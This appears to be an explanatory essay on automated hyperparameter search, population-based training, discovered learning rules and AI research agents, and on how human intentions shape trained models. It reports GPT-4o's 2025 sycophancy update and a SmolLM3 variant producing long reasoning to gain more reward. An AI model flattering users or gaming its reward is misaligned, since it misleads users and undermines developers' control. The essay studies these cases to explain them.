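# Automated hyperparameter search, run selection and experiment design, and what remains of human intention

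## The training run and the choices made around it

Automated hyperparameter search is the use of a program to choose the settings under which a machine-learning model trains. People or programs must also choose the data, compare the resulting models, decide which to keep and plan the next experiment. For decades researchers did most of this work by hand, largely by trial and error, although formal methods existed for parts of it. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) traces some of these methods to the statistics of experimental design in the early 1950s, and notes that another program had adjusted AlphaGo's settings before it beat Lee Sedol at Go in 2016. The technical choices made around training also affect how a model behaves towards the people who use it, sometimes in ways nobody intended.

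### What a run adjusts and what it takes as given

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Training feeds the network examples, measures its error with a formula called the loss, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. These steps repeat, often millions of times, in a process called the inner loop. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text, and the loss measures how badly the model predicted each next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A run is one execution of the inner loop with one set of choices, and a checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at some point in a run.

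The inner loop changes only the weights. Settings fixed from outside the loop are called hyperparameters. They include the number of layers in the network, the mix of texts, the loss formula, the batch size (how much text the network processes between updates) and the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights). *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), an account by the open-source AI company Hugging Face of how its staff train language models, shows how much one hyperparameter can matter. In a small experiment, the staff trained the same model at four learning rates. At 0.05 the loss rose sharply early on and never recovered. At 0.0001 training was stable but slow, and the two rates in between did about equally well.

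Hyperparameters can also change which method looks best. Franceschi and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment in which Yogatama and co-workers classified electronics reviews as positive or negative. Logistic regression, an old, simple technique, reached 91.56 per cent accuracy after a search over seven hyperparameters, while one of the neural networks then regarded as the state of the art reached 91.58 per cent.

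The outer loop is the repeated choice of settings, data, runs and experiments around the inner loop, which is the training run. *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* (2021) describes machine learning as a "double-loop optimization problem".

### The two-level problem

Let *h* stand for a full set of settings and *w* for the weights. The outer loop then faces this problem:

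$$h^{*} = \arg\max_{h \in H} M(w^{*}(h)), \qquad w^{*}(h) = \arg\min_{w} L(w, h)$$

The inner loop, on the right, searches for the weights *w\*(h)* that minimize the loss *L* under the settings *h*. The outer loop, on the left, searches for the settings whose trained weights score highest on the metric *M*, which is used to compare runs or checkpoints. The search space *H* contains the alternatives that the procedure may try.

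*Bilevel Programming for Hyperparameter Optimization and Meta-Learning* (2018) uses ridge regression as its example, and a version with one weight is enough to show the nesting. The model predicts *y = wx*. There is one training example, *x* = 1 and *y* = 3, and one held-out example, *x* = 1 and *y* = 2. The loss is (3 − *w*)² + *hw*², where *h* is a penalty on large weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives *w\*(h)* = 3/(1 + *h*). With no penalty, the run returns *w* = 3, which fits the training example perfectly but misses the held-out one by 1. With *h* = 0.5, it returns *w* = 2, which misses the training example by 1 but fits the held-out one perfectly. If the outer loop compared settings by training error, it would always choose *h* = 0, so researchers compute the metric on separate data. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that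 a search can still overfit to the held-out data if it keeps reusing it.

The formula simplifies what happens in practice. Training rarely reaches the true minimum of the loss, so *w\*(h)* is better read as whatever weights the run produces. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) write it that way in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, as the result of a chain of update steps. They also observe that the metric people care about often differs from the objective the inner loop optimises. For example, developers may train a translation model on one objective but judge it by BLEU, a standard score for translation quality.

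The larger obstacle is computing time, because finding the value of *M* for a single *h* requires a complete training run. Franceschi and colleagues report that this takes more than two hours on one cloud machine for a mid-sized image classifier, and for a language model it can take weeks on hundreds of processors. Developers therefore settle for reasonably good settings, which they find on small runs and carry over to the large one. The formula also takes *H* and *M* as given, so someone has to choose both beforehand. *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* argues that the way researchers choose hyperparameters can lead them to false conclusions.

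### Nine choices in the making of one small model

Hugging Face developed SmolLM3, a language model with three billion parameters, in 2025. The team made nearly all the choices by hand and described the work in unusual detail, including its mistakes.

1. Purpose. The team wanted a model that could run on a phone, work in several European languages, and cope with mathematics, code and long documents. It saw few strong open models of that size. These aims fixed the number of weights before any experiment began.

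2. Metric. Researchers assembled a suite of public tests covering school science, common sense, arithmetic and programming, and dropped one test as too noisy. They declined to rely on the loss alone. Wikipedia is easier to predict than ordinary web pages, so training on it lowers the loss without necessarily giving a more capable model.

3. Search space. The team ruled out one family of architectures because it needs too much memory for a phone, and another because three months left too little time to explore it. What remained was a set of variations on the company's previous model.

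4. Budget. The company secured 384 processors for about a month. That allowed training on roughly 11 trillion tokens, so the hardware on hand largely determined the length of the run.

5. Candidate settings. Researchers started from values that had worked for others and tested changes one at a time, in more than 100 short trial runs. A learning rate of 0.0002 clearly beat 0.0001. A rate of 0.0003 did slightly better still, but the team judged that it made a long run more likely to become unstable, and kept 0.0002.

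6. Which run to keep. After a trillion tokens the new model was scoring below its smaller predecessor at the same stage. The team traced the fault to a bug in how the software set the initial weights, abandoned the run and started again. The released model came from no single run. According to Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025), the team averaged several late checkpoints and blended the result with an earlier one, in proportions of 0.9 to 0.1, because that mixture restored a lost skill with long texts.

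7. What to try next. A change that helped became part of the baseline for the next test. Failures also set the agenda. When a trial version stopped reasoning after the first turn of a conversation, researchers built a dataset of longer conversations to correct it, and had another company's language model write much of it.

8. When to stop. Hugging Face advises teams to set a deadline for exploration and hold to it. The SmolLM3 team skipped reinforcement learning, a further stage of training, mostly for lack of time.

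9. Whether to release. Hugging Face published the model on 8 July 2025, together with the recipe.

People made all nine choices, but in different senses. The team deliberated about the purpose. It tested several batch sizes, found that they scored almost alike, and took the one that ran fastest. Some optimiser settings were standard values that other laboratories had reused for years, so the people who originally chose them did so without SmolLM3 in mind. The team selected the blend of checkpoints by score.

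The outer loop also used a lot of compute. Trial runs and debugging took about 161,000 processor-hours, compared with 276,000 for the main run. In past projects, Hugging Face had tried automated methods for choosing the data mixture and found that they did no better than careful manual tests, so at that point it had little reason to automate the task. This is one company's experience with two methods, and it is weak evidence about newer ones.

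The process is also less linear than a numbered list suggests. Lindauer, Karl and colleagues (2024) note in *Position*, a paper on automated machine learning, that practitioners often do not know their own constraints and preferences until they see intermediate results. Some aims, such as fairness and interpretability, are hard to put into a single number beforehand. People who use automated tools therefore still tend to define success, limit the search space and check the winning result for signs that something went wrong. Developers express much of what they want from a model at those points, and some of it only after they see a result they dislike.

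### Dispositions that no setting mentions

A disposition is a model's stable tendency to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances. A sycophantic model, for example, tends to agree with the user even when the user is mistaken. Establishing that a model has this disposition takes a pattern across many users and subjects, not one flattering reply. Developers can address sycophancy in a specification, a written statement of how a model should behave, and OpenAI's specification explicitly discourages it. But a training configuration has no setting for how much the model should agree with users, so the model's tendency comes from settings and data that developers chose for other reasons.

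OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic. The update came from post-training, the stage that turns a base language model into an assistant with particular skills and manners. In part of that stage, the model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes the kinds that score highly more likely. Developers choose how much each signal counts in the outer loop. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that developers had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to improve memory and bring in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings probably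 added to the sycophancy because users sometimes prefer to be agreed with.

In this early assessment, the company did not say how much each change contributed. The mechanism is still plausible, and it exposes a weakness in the sensible habit of testing changes one at a time. To find out what the changes do together, a team also has to test the combination, and test it for the right behaviour.

OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff weighed those doubts against the favourable results, launched the update, and began to withdraw it on 28 April. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that qualities such as being supportive "can have unintended side effects".

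Less serious cases turn up in ordinary development. While working on an earlier SmolLM model, Hugging Face fine-tuned it on a dataset that seemed excellent but was heavily weighted towards science. The model then answered "How are you?" with equations. During work on SmolLM3, a processing bug deleted every system message (the instruction that sets the assistant's role) from the training conversations, and the model ignored requests to speak as a pirate. The team found the bug by chatting with the model, because the test scores had looked fine and did not change when the bug was fixed. After the release, researchers tried to improve the answers in the model's concise mode while keeping them about the same length. They trained it with rewards for correct answers to mathematics problems, and it began to produce long chains of reasoning because these earned more reward.

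In each of these cases people made the choices and noticed the result. Programs can now make much of the selection themselves. Population-based training, a method from Jaderberg and colleagues, copies the better runs and changes their settings during training. Research agents, which are language models with tools, can do more of the work around the training run by proposing, coding, running and interpreting experiments. *NeoResearch* (2026), a system that searches for time-series models, adjusts learning rates, revises designs, assesses whether further training is worthwhile and picks the final model by its error on held-out data.

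We can view the developers and their training pipeline as one system, the composite. While people choose the hyperparameters, runs and experiments, the composite is partly human, and it is easy to say whose purposes it serves. As machines take over these choices, the composite may become wholly artificial. It might or might not then remain goal-directed, meaning that it would change its actions if reaching the same outcome required different ones.

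The other question is what part human intentions still play in determining the trained model's dispositions. OpenAI's staff wanted a supportive assistant and had written down that they did not want a sycophantic one. They also chose the reward signals and launched the model after hearing testers' doubts. Theories of intention differ on whether the model's sycophancy was an accident, a risk the staff accepted or something closer to their own doing. The question would be even harder to answer if a program had chosen the reward signals.

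## Automated search over settings

The SmolLM3 team chose most of its settings by testing one change at a time. In automated search, a program does that part of the outer loop. A person defines the search space, metric and budget, and the program proposes settings, launches runs and compares their scores. The main methods differ in how they generate the next settings and in how much training they do with settings that look poor.

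### Random search and Bayesian optimisation

In random search, the user gives a range for each hyperparameter, for example learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.01. The program draws a value from each range, trains a model to the end, records the score and starts again. When the budget runs out, it returns the settings that scored best.

This works better than it sounds. If a fraction *p* of all possible draws would count as good, the chance that at least one of *n* independent draws is good is

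$$1-(1-p)^{n}$$

With 81 draws, the chance of landing at least once in the best 5 per cent of the settings within the user's chosen ranges is about 98 per cent. But if every learning rate in the range is too high, the selected one will be too. With many hyperparameters, the acceptable settings may fill far less than 5 per cent of the space. Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016) note in *Hyperband* that the search slows exponentially as hyperparameters are added, and that Bayesian optimisation, the main alternative, has the same problem unless one assumes more about the structure of the space.

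People who use random search choose the ranges, the metric and the number of trials in advance. A random number generator picks the settings for each trial, and the results don't affect later draws.

Bayesian optimisation does use earlier results. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) presents the validation loss (the loss on held-out data) as an expensive black box: the only way to learn its value for some settings is to train a model with them. The program therefore fits a cheap statistical model to the scores so far. For any untried settings *h*, this model gives a predicted score μ(*h*) and a measure of uncertainty σ(*h*). A second formula, the acquisition function, turns the two numbers into a priority. One common version is

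$$a(h)=\mu(h)+\kappa\,\sigma(h)$$

and the program next tries the settings with the highest *a(h)*.

Suppose the predicted accuracy is 80 per cent near settings that have already done well, with an uncertainty of 1, and 78 per cent in an unexplored region, with an uncertainty of 4. If κ is 1, the priorities are 81 and 82, so the next run goes to the unexplored region. If that run reaches only 75 per cent, the program refits the model, and the prediction and uncertainty for that region both fall. The following run then probably returns to the area near the settings that had done well. If κ had been 0.25, the priorities would have been 80.25 and 79, and the program would have stayed near those settings from the start.

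The user, or whoever wrote the software's defaults, still chooses the kind of statistical model, the acquisition function and the value of κ. These choices matter, and Li and colleagues cite an example in which poor initial assumptions about the score made the model learn drastically more slowly from each new observation. The software picks the individual trials, and nobody has to look at the predictions it uses to rank them.

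The benefit of Bayesian optimisation over random search varies. According to Li and colleagues, earlier studies found Bayesian optimisation better on a few benchmarks and about equal when there were many hyperparameters. In their own tests on three image datasets, they included random search with twice the budget as a baseline. The standard Bayesian methods did not consistently beat this baseline, but two methods that stopped weak runs early did. One was a Bayesian method and the other was Hyperband, which Li and colleagues developed.

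### Stopping weak runs early

Successive halving gives many candidates a little training, then trains only the high scorers further. The original version discards the worse half in each round. A common variant keeps the best third and triples their training. Li and colleagues work through an example of this variant with 81 configurations, or complete sets of settings, measuring training in passes through the data.

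| Round | Configurations | Units for each | Units in the round |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 81 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 81 |

The total is 405 units if every round starts its runs from scratch. Training all 81 configurations for 81 units each would take 6,561, about sixteen times as much. If the survivors instead resume from their checkpoints, the second round needs only two more units per run, the third needs six, and the total drops to 297.

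The saving depends on early scores predicting later ones reasonably well. The first cut discards 54 configurations after a single pass through the data, so one that ranks 28th is lost even if it would have finished first after 81 passes. Configurations with low learning rates are at risk because they often improve slowly at first. The user sets the number of candidates, the fraction to keep and the smallest budget, but never sees how the 80 discarded configurations would have finished.

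For a given budget, the user also has to choose between many candidates with short trials and fewer with longer ones. *Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2020), a review of search methods, calls this allocation of resources the major drawback of successive halving. Hyperband avoids the choice by running several versions of successive halving, called brackets. The 81-unit example has five. The most aggressive is the one in the table, and the most cautious trains five configurations to the end, which is ordinary random search. Each bracket has a budget of 405 units, so a full pass uses at most 2,025, less than a third of 6,561.

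Li and colleagues tested the brackets separately on a small network that reads handwritten digits. Averaged over 70 trials, a bracket between the most aggressive and the most cautious did best, and Hyperband came close to it. On a variety of problems, Hyperband ran 5 to 30 times faster than popular Bayesian methods, although those methods were competitive on a dataset of house numbers. Hyperband draws its candidates at random without learning from those it has already tried, which *DEHB* (2021) identifies as a weakness in longer searches. *DEHB* therefore combines Hyperband with an evolutionary search.

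### Changing the settings while the model trains

The methods so far look for one set of settings to use from the beginning of a run to the end. Population-based training changes the settings during the run. It starts like random search, with a population of workers that train at the same time, each with its own initial weights and settings. At intervals it carries out these steps:

1. Score every worker's current model on the metric.
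2. Have each weak worker copy the weights and settings of a stronger one.
3. Randomly alter the copied settings.
4. Continue training from the copied weights.

One version that Jaderberg and colleagues tested in 2017 replaces the bottom 20 per cent of workers with copies from the top 20 per cent. With 20 workers ranked from highest score to lowest, workers 17 to 20 each draw one of workers 1 to 4 at random. For example, worker 18 might draw worker 2, which has a learning rate of 0.0005 and an entropy cost (a setting that encourages varied actions) of 0.01. Worker 18 then replaces its own weights with those of worker 2. The program multiplies each copied setting by either 1.2 or 0.8 at random, so the new learning rate is 0.0006 or 0.0004 and the new entropy cost is 0.012 or 0.008. Workers 1 to 16 carry on as before, so the 20 runs briefly have only 16 different sets of weights. In practice,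 each worker goes through this step whenever it has trained for long enough, so the workers never have to stop and wait for each other.

This method picks settings and runs in one operation, whereas the SmolLM3 team made the two decisions separately. The final weights may have passed through several workers, and they have trained under a schedule of changing settings. When the researchers used the method's final settings throughout a new run, the results were worse, which suggests that the schedule itself matters.

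The 2017 experiments compared the method with random search on the same number of workers. On 15 levels of DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional game environments, average performance rose from 93 to 106 per cent of the human level. On four Atari games it rose from 147 to 181 per cent, and on six StarCraft II exercises from 36 to 39 per cent. For English-to-German translation, the baseline used settings that researchers had already tuned heavily, and the method raised the test score from 22.30 to 22.65 BLEU. The comparisons show that the method could improve on well-tuned baselines, sometimes only slightly, though the systems are long out of date.

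For translation, the search produced a learning-rate schedule much like the hand-made one. The dropout rate, which sets how much of the network is randomly switched off during training, rose almost tenfold, fell back to where it had started and then slowly climbed again. Jaderberg and colleagues remark that human experts do not consider schedules of this kind. Developers could read the schedule in a log afterwards, but nobody had chosen it or had a reason for the second climb.

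Developers fix the metric, the population size, which settings may vary, their starting ranges and the rules for copying and altering them. They no longer control which initial network the final model descends from. In each of the two experiments for which Jaderberg and colleagues drew family trees, every final model descended from a single initial worker. Some of that worker's success may have been luck. Jaderberg and colleagues count it as an advantage that agents which happen to explore well spread quickly through the population. Copying also spreads whatever else is in those agents' weights, including traits the metric does not measure.

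### The cost of comparing current scores

Population-based training is greedy, meaning it favours whatever scores best now. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (Dalibard and Jaderberg, 2021) shows how this can produce poor learning-rate schedules. Good schedules often keep the learning rate high for much of the run and lower it late. But lowering it usually brings an immediate gain in accuracy, so the method copies workers that lower it early and replaces the rest. On ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, the method's schedules led to an average accuracy of 71.7 per cent, compared with 76.6 per cent for a hand-tuned schedule.

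Their fix, FIRE PBT, splits the workers into groups. Workers in one group still compete on current accuracy. Those in a second group are ranked by how quickly their models would improve under the settings that the first group has found. A separate worker, the evaluator, measures this by copying a model's weights, training them with those settings and recording the learning curve. This allows a model with a high learning rate to survive even if its current accuracy is lower. If the evaluator's copy is improving significantly faster than the best model in the first group, the copy replaces that model. The schedules found this way reached 76.5 per cent, almost the same as the hand-tuned schedule.

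The repair assumes, as the two researchers openly state, that when two similar networks train under similar settings, the one that improves faster will end up better. It also adds new settings for people to choose, such as the number of groups and the number of workers in each. The fault was easy to see because a good hand-tuned schedule already existed, which revealed a gap of almost five points. The same fault could go unnoticed in a setting that nobody had tuned well by hand.

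### Evolved rewards in Capture the Flag

The same method can vary the reward, the number that reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues did this in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018; published in *Science* in 2019), where they trained a population of 30 agents to play Capture the Flag in a version of the video game Quake III. In the game, two teams try to carry off each other's flag, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins.

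A match takes thousands of actions, so a single reward at the end gives the agent little to learn from. An agent that trained on the match result alone learned nothing. The usual remedy is for a designer to award points for useful events along the way. Quake's own scheme gives 6 points for capturing the flag, 1 for picking it up and 2 for tagging an opponent who is carrying it. The researchers instead gave each agent, which they called For the Win, its own table of internal rewards *r* for 13 such events, and let population-based training adjust the tables. With *e*ₜ for the event at step *t*, the two levels are

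$$\text{inner: } \max_{w}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(e_t)\Big] \qquad\qquad \text{outer: } \max_{r,\,h}\ P(\text{win})$$

The inner loop adjusts an agent's weights *w* to increase the internal reward it collects, with a discount factor γ of 0.99 making later rewards count slightly less. The outer loop compares agents by their estimated chance of beating one another. The weaker agent copies the stronger one's weights, rewards and settings, and each copied value then has a 5 per cent chance of rising or falling by a fifth.

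Over roughly 450,000 games, the agents' large early reward for picking up the opponents' flag shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for losing a flag doubled. Following a teammate became common midway through training and then mostly disappeared. Defending the home base became more frequent towards the end, in line with the larger penalty, though no person had chosen that penalty or asked for more defending.

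In a tournament with 40 people, teams of two finished agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than teams of two humans. Agents that used Quake's points instead levelled off below strong human players. After six hours, two professional games testers found a reliable way to win on one fixed map by charting the routes the agents preferred and avoiding them. When the maps changed from game to game, the testers won only a quarter of the time. The agents' preference for certain routes is a small example of a disposition that isn't listed in any reward table.

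The researchers fixed winning as the aim, chose the 13 events, and decided whether each would begin as a reward or a penalty. They gave each event a random starting size between 0.1 and 10. They also designed the network, the maps and the matchmaking. They left the relative importance of the events to the search, which is a large part of what a designer normally decides. They could still read the outcome, since it was a table of 13 numbers.

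### A learning rule without an equation

Reinforcement learning also needs an update rule, which turns an agent's experience into changes to its weights. Researchers have normally written these rules as equations. In *disco rl* (*Nature*, 2025), Oh, Kemaev and colleagues describe a rule that a machine discovered. The rule is a neural network, called the meta-network, that produces the loss the agents minimise.

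Many agents, each in its own environment, train with the same meta-network. Its weights are random at first, so the agents learn in an essentially random way. The program estimates how well they perform and calculates a meta-gradient, the direction in which to change the meta-network so that agents trained with it would do better. It makes a small change in that direction and repeats the process. After discovery, researchers can use the resulting rule to train new agents in other environments.

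The agents also output numbers that serve as predictions, though nobody has assigned them a meaning. The meta-network determines how these numbers are used in learning. In a conventional method, a designer decides what an output will estimate, such as the value of an action. When the researchers examined the numbers, they found that some were predictions of upcoming large rewards or of how varied the agent's own future actions would be. An earlier project, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, also set out to discover both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from the predictions.

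The researchers discovered a first version of the rule using 57 Atari games, then tested it unchanged on two unfamiliar families of games. They discovered a second version using all three families and tried both versions on further games, including Sokoban and NetHack. According to Oh and colleagues, the rule beat or matched the best existing ones on a number of benchmarks, and it improved as more environments were added to the discovery process.

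In the two-level problem, people had to supply the loss *L* before any search could start, but here the outer loop produces it. People still choose the environments, their rewards, the measure of performance and the design of both networks. They do not write the update rule and cannot read it like an equation, although Google DeepMind has released the weights and anyone can run it.

Machine discovery can lead to a rule that people can read. In *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, researchers used a machine to learn one component of an update rule, analysed the result, and used what they had understood to write a new rule with an explicit formula. This restores some human understanding but adds a stage of work. How the various approaches compare is not well established. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that the practice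 of learning algorithms from data is becoming more popular, but that comparisons between the methods were severely lacking before their study.

### Whether a search deliberates

Random search, successive halving and population-based training replace deliberation with trial and selection. Deliberating about a setting ordinarily means weighing reasons for and against several alternatives before choosing one. Random search instead tries settings drawn at random, successive halving ranks candidates only after training them, and population-based training copies what has scored well and alters it at random.

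Bayesian optimisation does not quite fit the description of trial and selection. The program estimates how well untried settings will score, and it sometimes passes over the safest option to get information about another. If deliberation is only working out which means best serves a given end, this could count as a thin form of it. The meta-gradient does not quite fit the description either, since it calculates which small change would help. But both methods take only the score into account.

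Even if some machine might one day intend a result, these search programs do not weigh one aim against another. The SmolLM3 team rejected a learning rate that scored slightly better in trials because they saw it as a risk to stability. A search that maximised the trial score would have chosen that rate. The team could have added a penalty for instability to the metric, but someone on the team would still have had to think of instability and decide how much it mattered.

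Still, automation has not displaced much careful thought, because researchers who tune by hand also try things and keep what scores well, as the SmolLM3 team did with its blend of checkpoints. But a person who runs the trials sees each result and can object to it for a reason nobody had written down beforehand. With 81 candidates and an automatic cut after one unit, that opportunity mostly disappears. People can still use their judgment when they set up the search and when they decide whether to accept the winner.

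### What users of automated tools do

Two interview studies give some idea of how people use those opportunities. Both concern automated machine learning (AutoML) tools, which combine a search over settings with other tasks, such as choosing the type of model and preparing the data. Xin, Wu and colleagues (*Whither AutoML?*, 2021) interviewed 16 users between October 2019 and March 2020. Sun, Song and colleagues (*AutoML in The Wild*, 2023) interviewed 19 in the summer of 2022.

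The users had largely handed over the search, and some were glad of it. One biomedical researcher told Xin and colleagues that the tool had found models the researcher would never have tried, and that these outperformed the conventional choices. A data scientist at a travel company had examined 50 models in the time a team working by hand needed for two or three. Most of the remaining human work came before or after the search. Participants spent about half their time preparing data and did roughly 80 per cent of those tasks manually. Many also built models by hand alongside the tool, to understand its results and correct its mistakes.

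Sun and colleagues found similar habits. A software engineer in finance described running a trusted older model for credit scores first, then comparing the new model's scores with it. A large difference could mean something was wrong. A research manager said that the most valuable part of his work was talking to industry experts, such as supply-chain managers, and turning what they knew into the model's objective. Another participant used a display of the tool's progress to cut unnecessary settings from later searches. In these cases people revised the metric or the search space in response to results.

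Two participants in the same interviews called AutoML a "double black-box" because the tool hides how it arrived at a model that is itself hard to understand. Some commercial tools gave users almost nothing to adjust, and one reported precision as its only measure of quality. Lindauer and colleagues cite a study in which people who knew little about machine learning tended to overestimate how well they understood the model a tool proposed. They also note that experts generally want less automation than beginners. Beginners may therefore be both the most likely to rely on the tool and the least able to notice a bad result.

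Xin and colleagues interviewed sixteen people, more than half of them recruited through personal connections, and concluded that human developers are indispensable and complete automation is infeasible. The interviews can show that users stepped in, and why, but not that every later tool would need them to. Lindauer and colleagues' argument for keeping experts involved is stronger where it concerns aims such as fairness, since a better search algorithm would not make these any easier to express as a metric. Their doubt that automated systems would soon produce major research breakthroughs without close human involvement is a forecast from 2024, and it depends on what the systems can do. The interviews are older than that forecast and predate today's research agents, and the tools they describe searched within limits their users had set.

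## AI agents that design and run experiments

Unlike an AutoML tool, a research agent can write alternatives that nobody listed beforehand. It consists of a language model and a program around it, called a scaffold or harness. The model reads its instructions and a record of the work so far, then issues a command, such as opening a file, searching the web or starting a training run. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the record. This cycle can go on for hours or days.

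*Athanor* (2026), which describes a system for post-training research, gives the example of an agent that was training a language model by reinforcement learning. The agent had set up a program to wake it when a given event appeared in the training log, and in the twelfth hour a new validation result woke it. The agent wrote a short script to count the model's answers that ran past the length limit and check how many of those had got stuck repeating themselves, by testing whether the last 6,000 characters compressed to less than 15 per cent of their size. It then read the training software's source code and wrote a new component that produces some of the practice answers by always taking the most likely next token, instead of picking tokens partly at random. The agent stopped the current job after 2 hours and 40 minutes and went on to train with the new component. A Bayesian search could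 have tried this only if someone had already added it to the search space.

Agents can also give reasons for what they try. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), the agent must log every hypothesis with its motivation, the related literature, the exact change, the budget and the result. It reads the log at the start of each session and runs one experiment at a time. As in any search, the rule for keeping a change is simple. The agent compares the result with the best version so far, then commits or discards the change. Unlike a random draw, the written motivation gives a person something to check and disagree with, though it doesn't prove that this reason produced the choice.

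Agents and search algorithms can also work together. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) includes one method in which a language model rewrites the whole training program and another in which it sets only 14 hyperparameters. In a hybrid called Centaur, 70 per cent of the trials use settings chosen by CMA-ES, a classical method that samples new settings around a moving average of those that scored best. In the other trials, the language model receives CMA-ES's current estimates, the five best configurations and the last 20 trials, and can override the algorithm's choice. Its prompt suggests overriding CMA-ES where, for example, the settings would probably cause the training run to run out of memory.

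### The three files of autoresearch

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, released *autoresearch*, a very small research agent project with three main files. An agent experiments on a small language model overnight, using one graphics processor (GPU), and the user wakes up to a log of the results (Karpathy, 2026).

| File | Contents | Who edits it |
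|---|---|---|
| `prepare.py` | Data preparation, fixed constants and the evaluation | Nobody |
| `train.py` | The model, the optimiser and the training loop | The agent |
| `program.md` | Instructions to the agent in ordinary language | The person |

The agent may change anything in `train.py`, including the architecture, the batch size and the way the weights update, but it may not change `prepare.py`. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), which uses the same task to test another agent, lists what this protects: the time limit, the maximum text length, the amount of evaluation text, the code that loads the data and the function that computes the score. That version of the task also forbids new software packages.

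Karpathy's idea is that the researcher writes `program.md` instead of editing the Python code. He deliberately kept the default version bare and expects people to improve it over time, much as they would a program. They can also add more agents.

Each run lasts five minutes, which allows about 12 experiments an hour. The metric is validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen text:

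$$\text{bits per byte}=\frac{-\sum_i \log_2 p(t_i)}{\text{number of bytes}}$$

Here *p(tᵢ)* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model with a larger vocabulary makes fewer but harder predictions, so average loss per token is not comparable between models with different vocabularies. Dividing by the number of bytes instead of tokens removes this problem. The fixed time limit also makes different designs comparable but, like the early cuts in successive halving, it disadvantages models that learn slowly at first.

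Kahn (2026), in *The Karpathy Loop*, reports that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Together, these sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11 per cent, so the gains did not depend entirely on the small model the agent had used. Some critics replied that this was AutoML under another name. Karpathy answered that the older methods were far weaker, because his agent writes arbitrary code, learns from previous experiments and has internet access. The critics are right that the cycle of trial and selection is old, but the proposals now come from a system that can read research papers.

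In a post on X quoted by Kahn, Karpathy said he expects the leading laboratories to use swarms of agents that tune small models and promote the best ideas to larger ones, while "humans (optionally) contribute on the edges". In autoresearch itself, those edges include the data, the metric, the time limit and the instructions.

### Three levels of delegation

How much a person delegates to an agent depends on what the agent may decide. Suppose a developer wants a model to be better at arithmetic. If she chooses 10,000 worked solutions and tells an agent to train the model on them, she delegates the execution, which here means writing the code, fixing errors and finding a learning rate that works.

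The developer could instead ask the agent to raise the model's score on an arithmetic test by any legitimate method. The agent would then choose the data and the training method, and decide when to give up on an approach. She would be delegating the strategy, and may not learn which method the agent used until it has finished.

Delegating the goal goes further. If she asked only for a more useful model, the agent would have to decide whether arithmetic mattered and what would count as success. Autoresearch delegates execution and much of the strategy, but it fixes the goal as a single number and the data as a given file.

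### Ten hours to post-train a model

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents do when they receive a goal and have to find the strategy. Each agent got a base model, a benchmark to improve on, internet access and ten hours on one GPU, but no starter code, training data or settings. The four base models included SmolLM3, and the seven benchmarks covered school arithmetic, competition mathematics, graduate-level science, programming, function calling (writing correct commands for other software), creative writing and health advice. The rules forbade training on the test data, changing the evaluation or submitting a different model.

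In one session, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach Google's Gemma-3-4B to write short programs. It assembled 203,178 training examples, using a filter to remove test problems, and started training. Almost six hours later, the job timed out when it was 38 per cent complete. With less than four hours left, the agent cut the set to 20,000 examples and used larger batches. The resulting model solved 28.7 per cent of the test problems, up from zero before training. A final run with 30,000 examples raised this to 37.3 per cent.

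The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2 per cent across all tasks. The official post-trained versions of the same models averaged 51.1 per cent and the untrained base models 7.5 per cent. But the base models reached 18.1 per cent when the prompt included worked examples. Much of the agents' gain may therefore have come from teaching the models to answer in the right format. Rank and colleagues expected scores up to about 30 per cent to be relatively easy to reach for that reason.

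On narrow tasks, agents sometimes got higher scores from a model than the company that released it. GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Gemma-3-4B to 89 per cent on function calling, compared with 67 per cent for Google's own version. For SmolLM3, an agent reached 91 per cent, while Hugging Face's release scored 84. The companies had used far more computing time, but they were building general-purpose models, while the agents had to improve only one score.

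These results date from March 2026. The top score had risen from 9.9 per cent, for a model released the previous September. In June, *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) raised GPT-5.4's average from 23.21 to 26.94 per cent by giving it workflows based on the experience of human engineers. The workflows require, for instance, a small trial before a large run and a written record of each iteration. When the researchers removed only the training workflow, the score on one base model fell from 32.6 to 20.2, below the 26.7 the agent scored with no workflows. Some of the decisions in such a run are therefore ones that human engineers made earlier and wrote down.

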